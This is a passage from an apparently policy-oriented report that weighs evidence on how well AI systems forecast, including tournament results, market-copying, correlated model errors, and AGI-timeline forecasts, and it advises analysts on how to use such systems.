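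On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup result is weaker evidence than the comparison with professionals, because the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and winning against hundreds of entrants usually takes some luck.

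Stories about trading profits have the same problem, because people hear much less about the developers who lost money. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a contest in which eight general-purpose models traded US technology shares. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Specialised forecasting systems may well do better, but a few big wins aren't enough evidence that they do.

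### Three objections to parity

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with people who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. This criticism is fair, since teamwork made forecasts considerably more accurate in the Good Judgment Project. But it doesn't explain the results from Metaculus, where the professionals were up to date and could talk to one another. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July, could still cite those professionals as leading every contest "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have since made that argument out of date.

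Good Judgment also complains that many market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really about data. Metaculus's spring results offer some support for the idea that bots do best on such questions. The bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost to them by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, although both samples were small.

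A second objection is that the systems may mostly be copying market prices. *The copier line* tested 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. The comparison puts entrants at a slight disadvantage because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they were shown was ten days older. But 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying that older price.

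This finding doesn't count against parity, because the superforecasters also saw the price and failed the corrected test. But it suggests that the systems may do worse where there is no good price. ForecastBench's baseline models, which lack the search tools of the top systems, scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Markets on AGI are thinly traded and their prices are biased towards 50%, so a system that relies on those prices will repeat their errors.

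An AI system's forecasts can be less accurate than a prediction market's and still contain information that the market price doesn't reflect. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, Bridgewater's system did slightly worse than the price, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone.

The third objection, that the questions resolve too soon, is the most serious for AGI forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and the questions in the spring tournament resolved by May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, but he says competent systems haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

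### Forecasting AI with AI

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. It gives few separate figures for the AI systems, so readers can't tell whether they did better or worse than people.

The usual instructions may contribute to the problem. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions but probably bad for AI benchmarks. According to the institute's staff, telling the system to assume fast progress only makes it raise its estimates on every AI question, without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

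AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition means. Its staff expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test. Until the results are out, officials shouldn't rely on an AI system to build the conditional trees described in the section on late-resolving forecasts.

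If the systems improve, they could make conditional forecasts far more useful. To estimate the effects of a licensing law, an AI system could make a forecast for every combination of ten other factors, which would be too much work for a human panel. The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

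### Why a crowd of models adds little

Forecasts from different models often err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors. By the formula for correlated forecasts, three such models give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred give only as much as 1.3. An analyst who finds that five AI systems agree on a date for AGI has therefore learned little more than she would from one.

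When combining forecasts, it helps to choose models that make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4 contributed more than its share to the best combinations because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used resolved questions to set weights for 15 models. A model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost no correlation with its accuracy.

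Adding weak models to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. A handful of good systems that use different models is probably enough.

The same problem could affect human forecasters. A preregistered study cited in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) found that AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, so forecasters have good reason to use it. But if most members of a panel consult the same few models, the members' errors will become more alike, and averaging their forecasts will help less. LEAP could ask panelists to record one forecast before they consult a model and another afterwards.

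### Jobs that AI systems can do now

The most advanced AI systems can write forecasting questions as well as answer them, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). AI systems could also test a question that a person has drafted. The labour department official could invent 50 outcomes for her question about office jobs and ask several models how the question should be settled under each one. Where the models disagree, her wording may be unclear. She should still check the results herself, because *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) lists shifting definitions among the models' main failings, along with giving too much weight to rumours and recent news.

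AI systems can also update forecasts every day, which few people would do for hundreds of questions. But repeated runs give different answers even when there is no news. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of six percentage points. The daily average will then typically change by about four points through chance alone with five runs a day, and by about one point with 50. An organiser should ignore changes smaller than these.

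AI systems can also help check whether forecasts are coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 30% from 2031 to 2040, and 60% by the end of 2040. The first two should add up to the third. A trader who could bet at these odds would buy one ticket on each of the two shorter periods, for 50 cents in total, and sell a ticket on the whole period for 60 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives in its period, so the payouts would cancel out and she would keep ten cents whatever happened.

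A simple program can find such errors in anyone's forecasts, and a language model can help by identifying which questions are logically connected. The models' own forecasts need the same check. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit a trader could make from models' forecasts about share returns, and found substantial incoherence. Irrelevant details in the question could make the incoherence ten times worse. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven leading models, and that persistent incoherence was a sign of error.

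Finally, AI forecasts can serve as a baseline. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasons from three companies' AI systems next to the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community. LEAP could do the same for questions about AI. Panelists should see the baseline only after giving their own forecasts, and any who disagree with it would then have to explain what it omits.

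### What would earn them weight on timelines

An AI system should have a record of forecasting AI questions before its forecasts of when AGI will arrive are given weight, even if it matches professional forecasters on questions about petrol prices. It should answer these AI questions, ideally several hundred on benchmarks, revenue, adoption and jobs, without seeing the panel's forecasts. The record should cover several years and show that the system is more accurate than trend extrapolation.

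Researchers could get some of this evidence sooner by using older models. A model whose training ended in 2024 could answer the AI Digest's questions about 2025, using only news from before the survey closed. Researchers could repeat this for other years and compare the models' accuracy at three months, one year and two years with that of people who answered the same questions. Older models are weaker than current ones, so poor results wouldn't prove that current models would also do poorly, but the comparison would show whether accuracy falls faster for models than for people as the horizon grows.

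The analyst also needs to check whether the systems' errors differ from the panel's, using the inclusion rule from the section on combining groups. If an AI system meets the rule on AI questions that have already resolved, she could give it a modest weight on questions a few years ahead and extend this to longer horizons as more forecasts resolve. For now, she should leave the systems' forecasts of AGI dates out of the pool and publish them separately.
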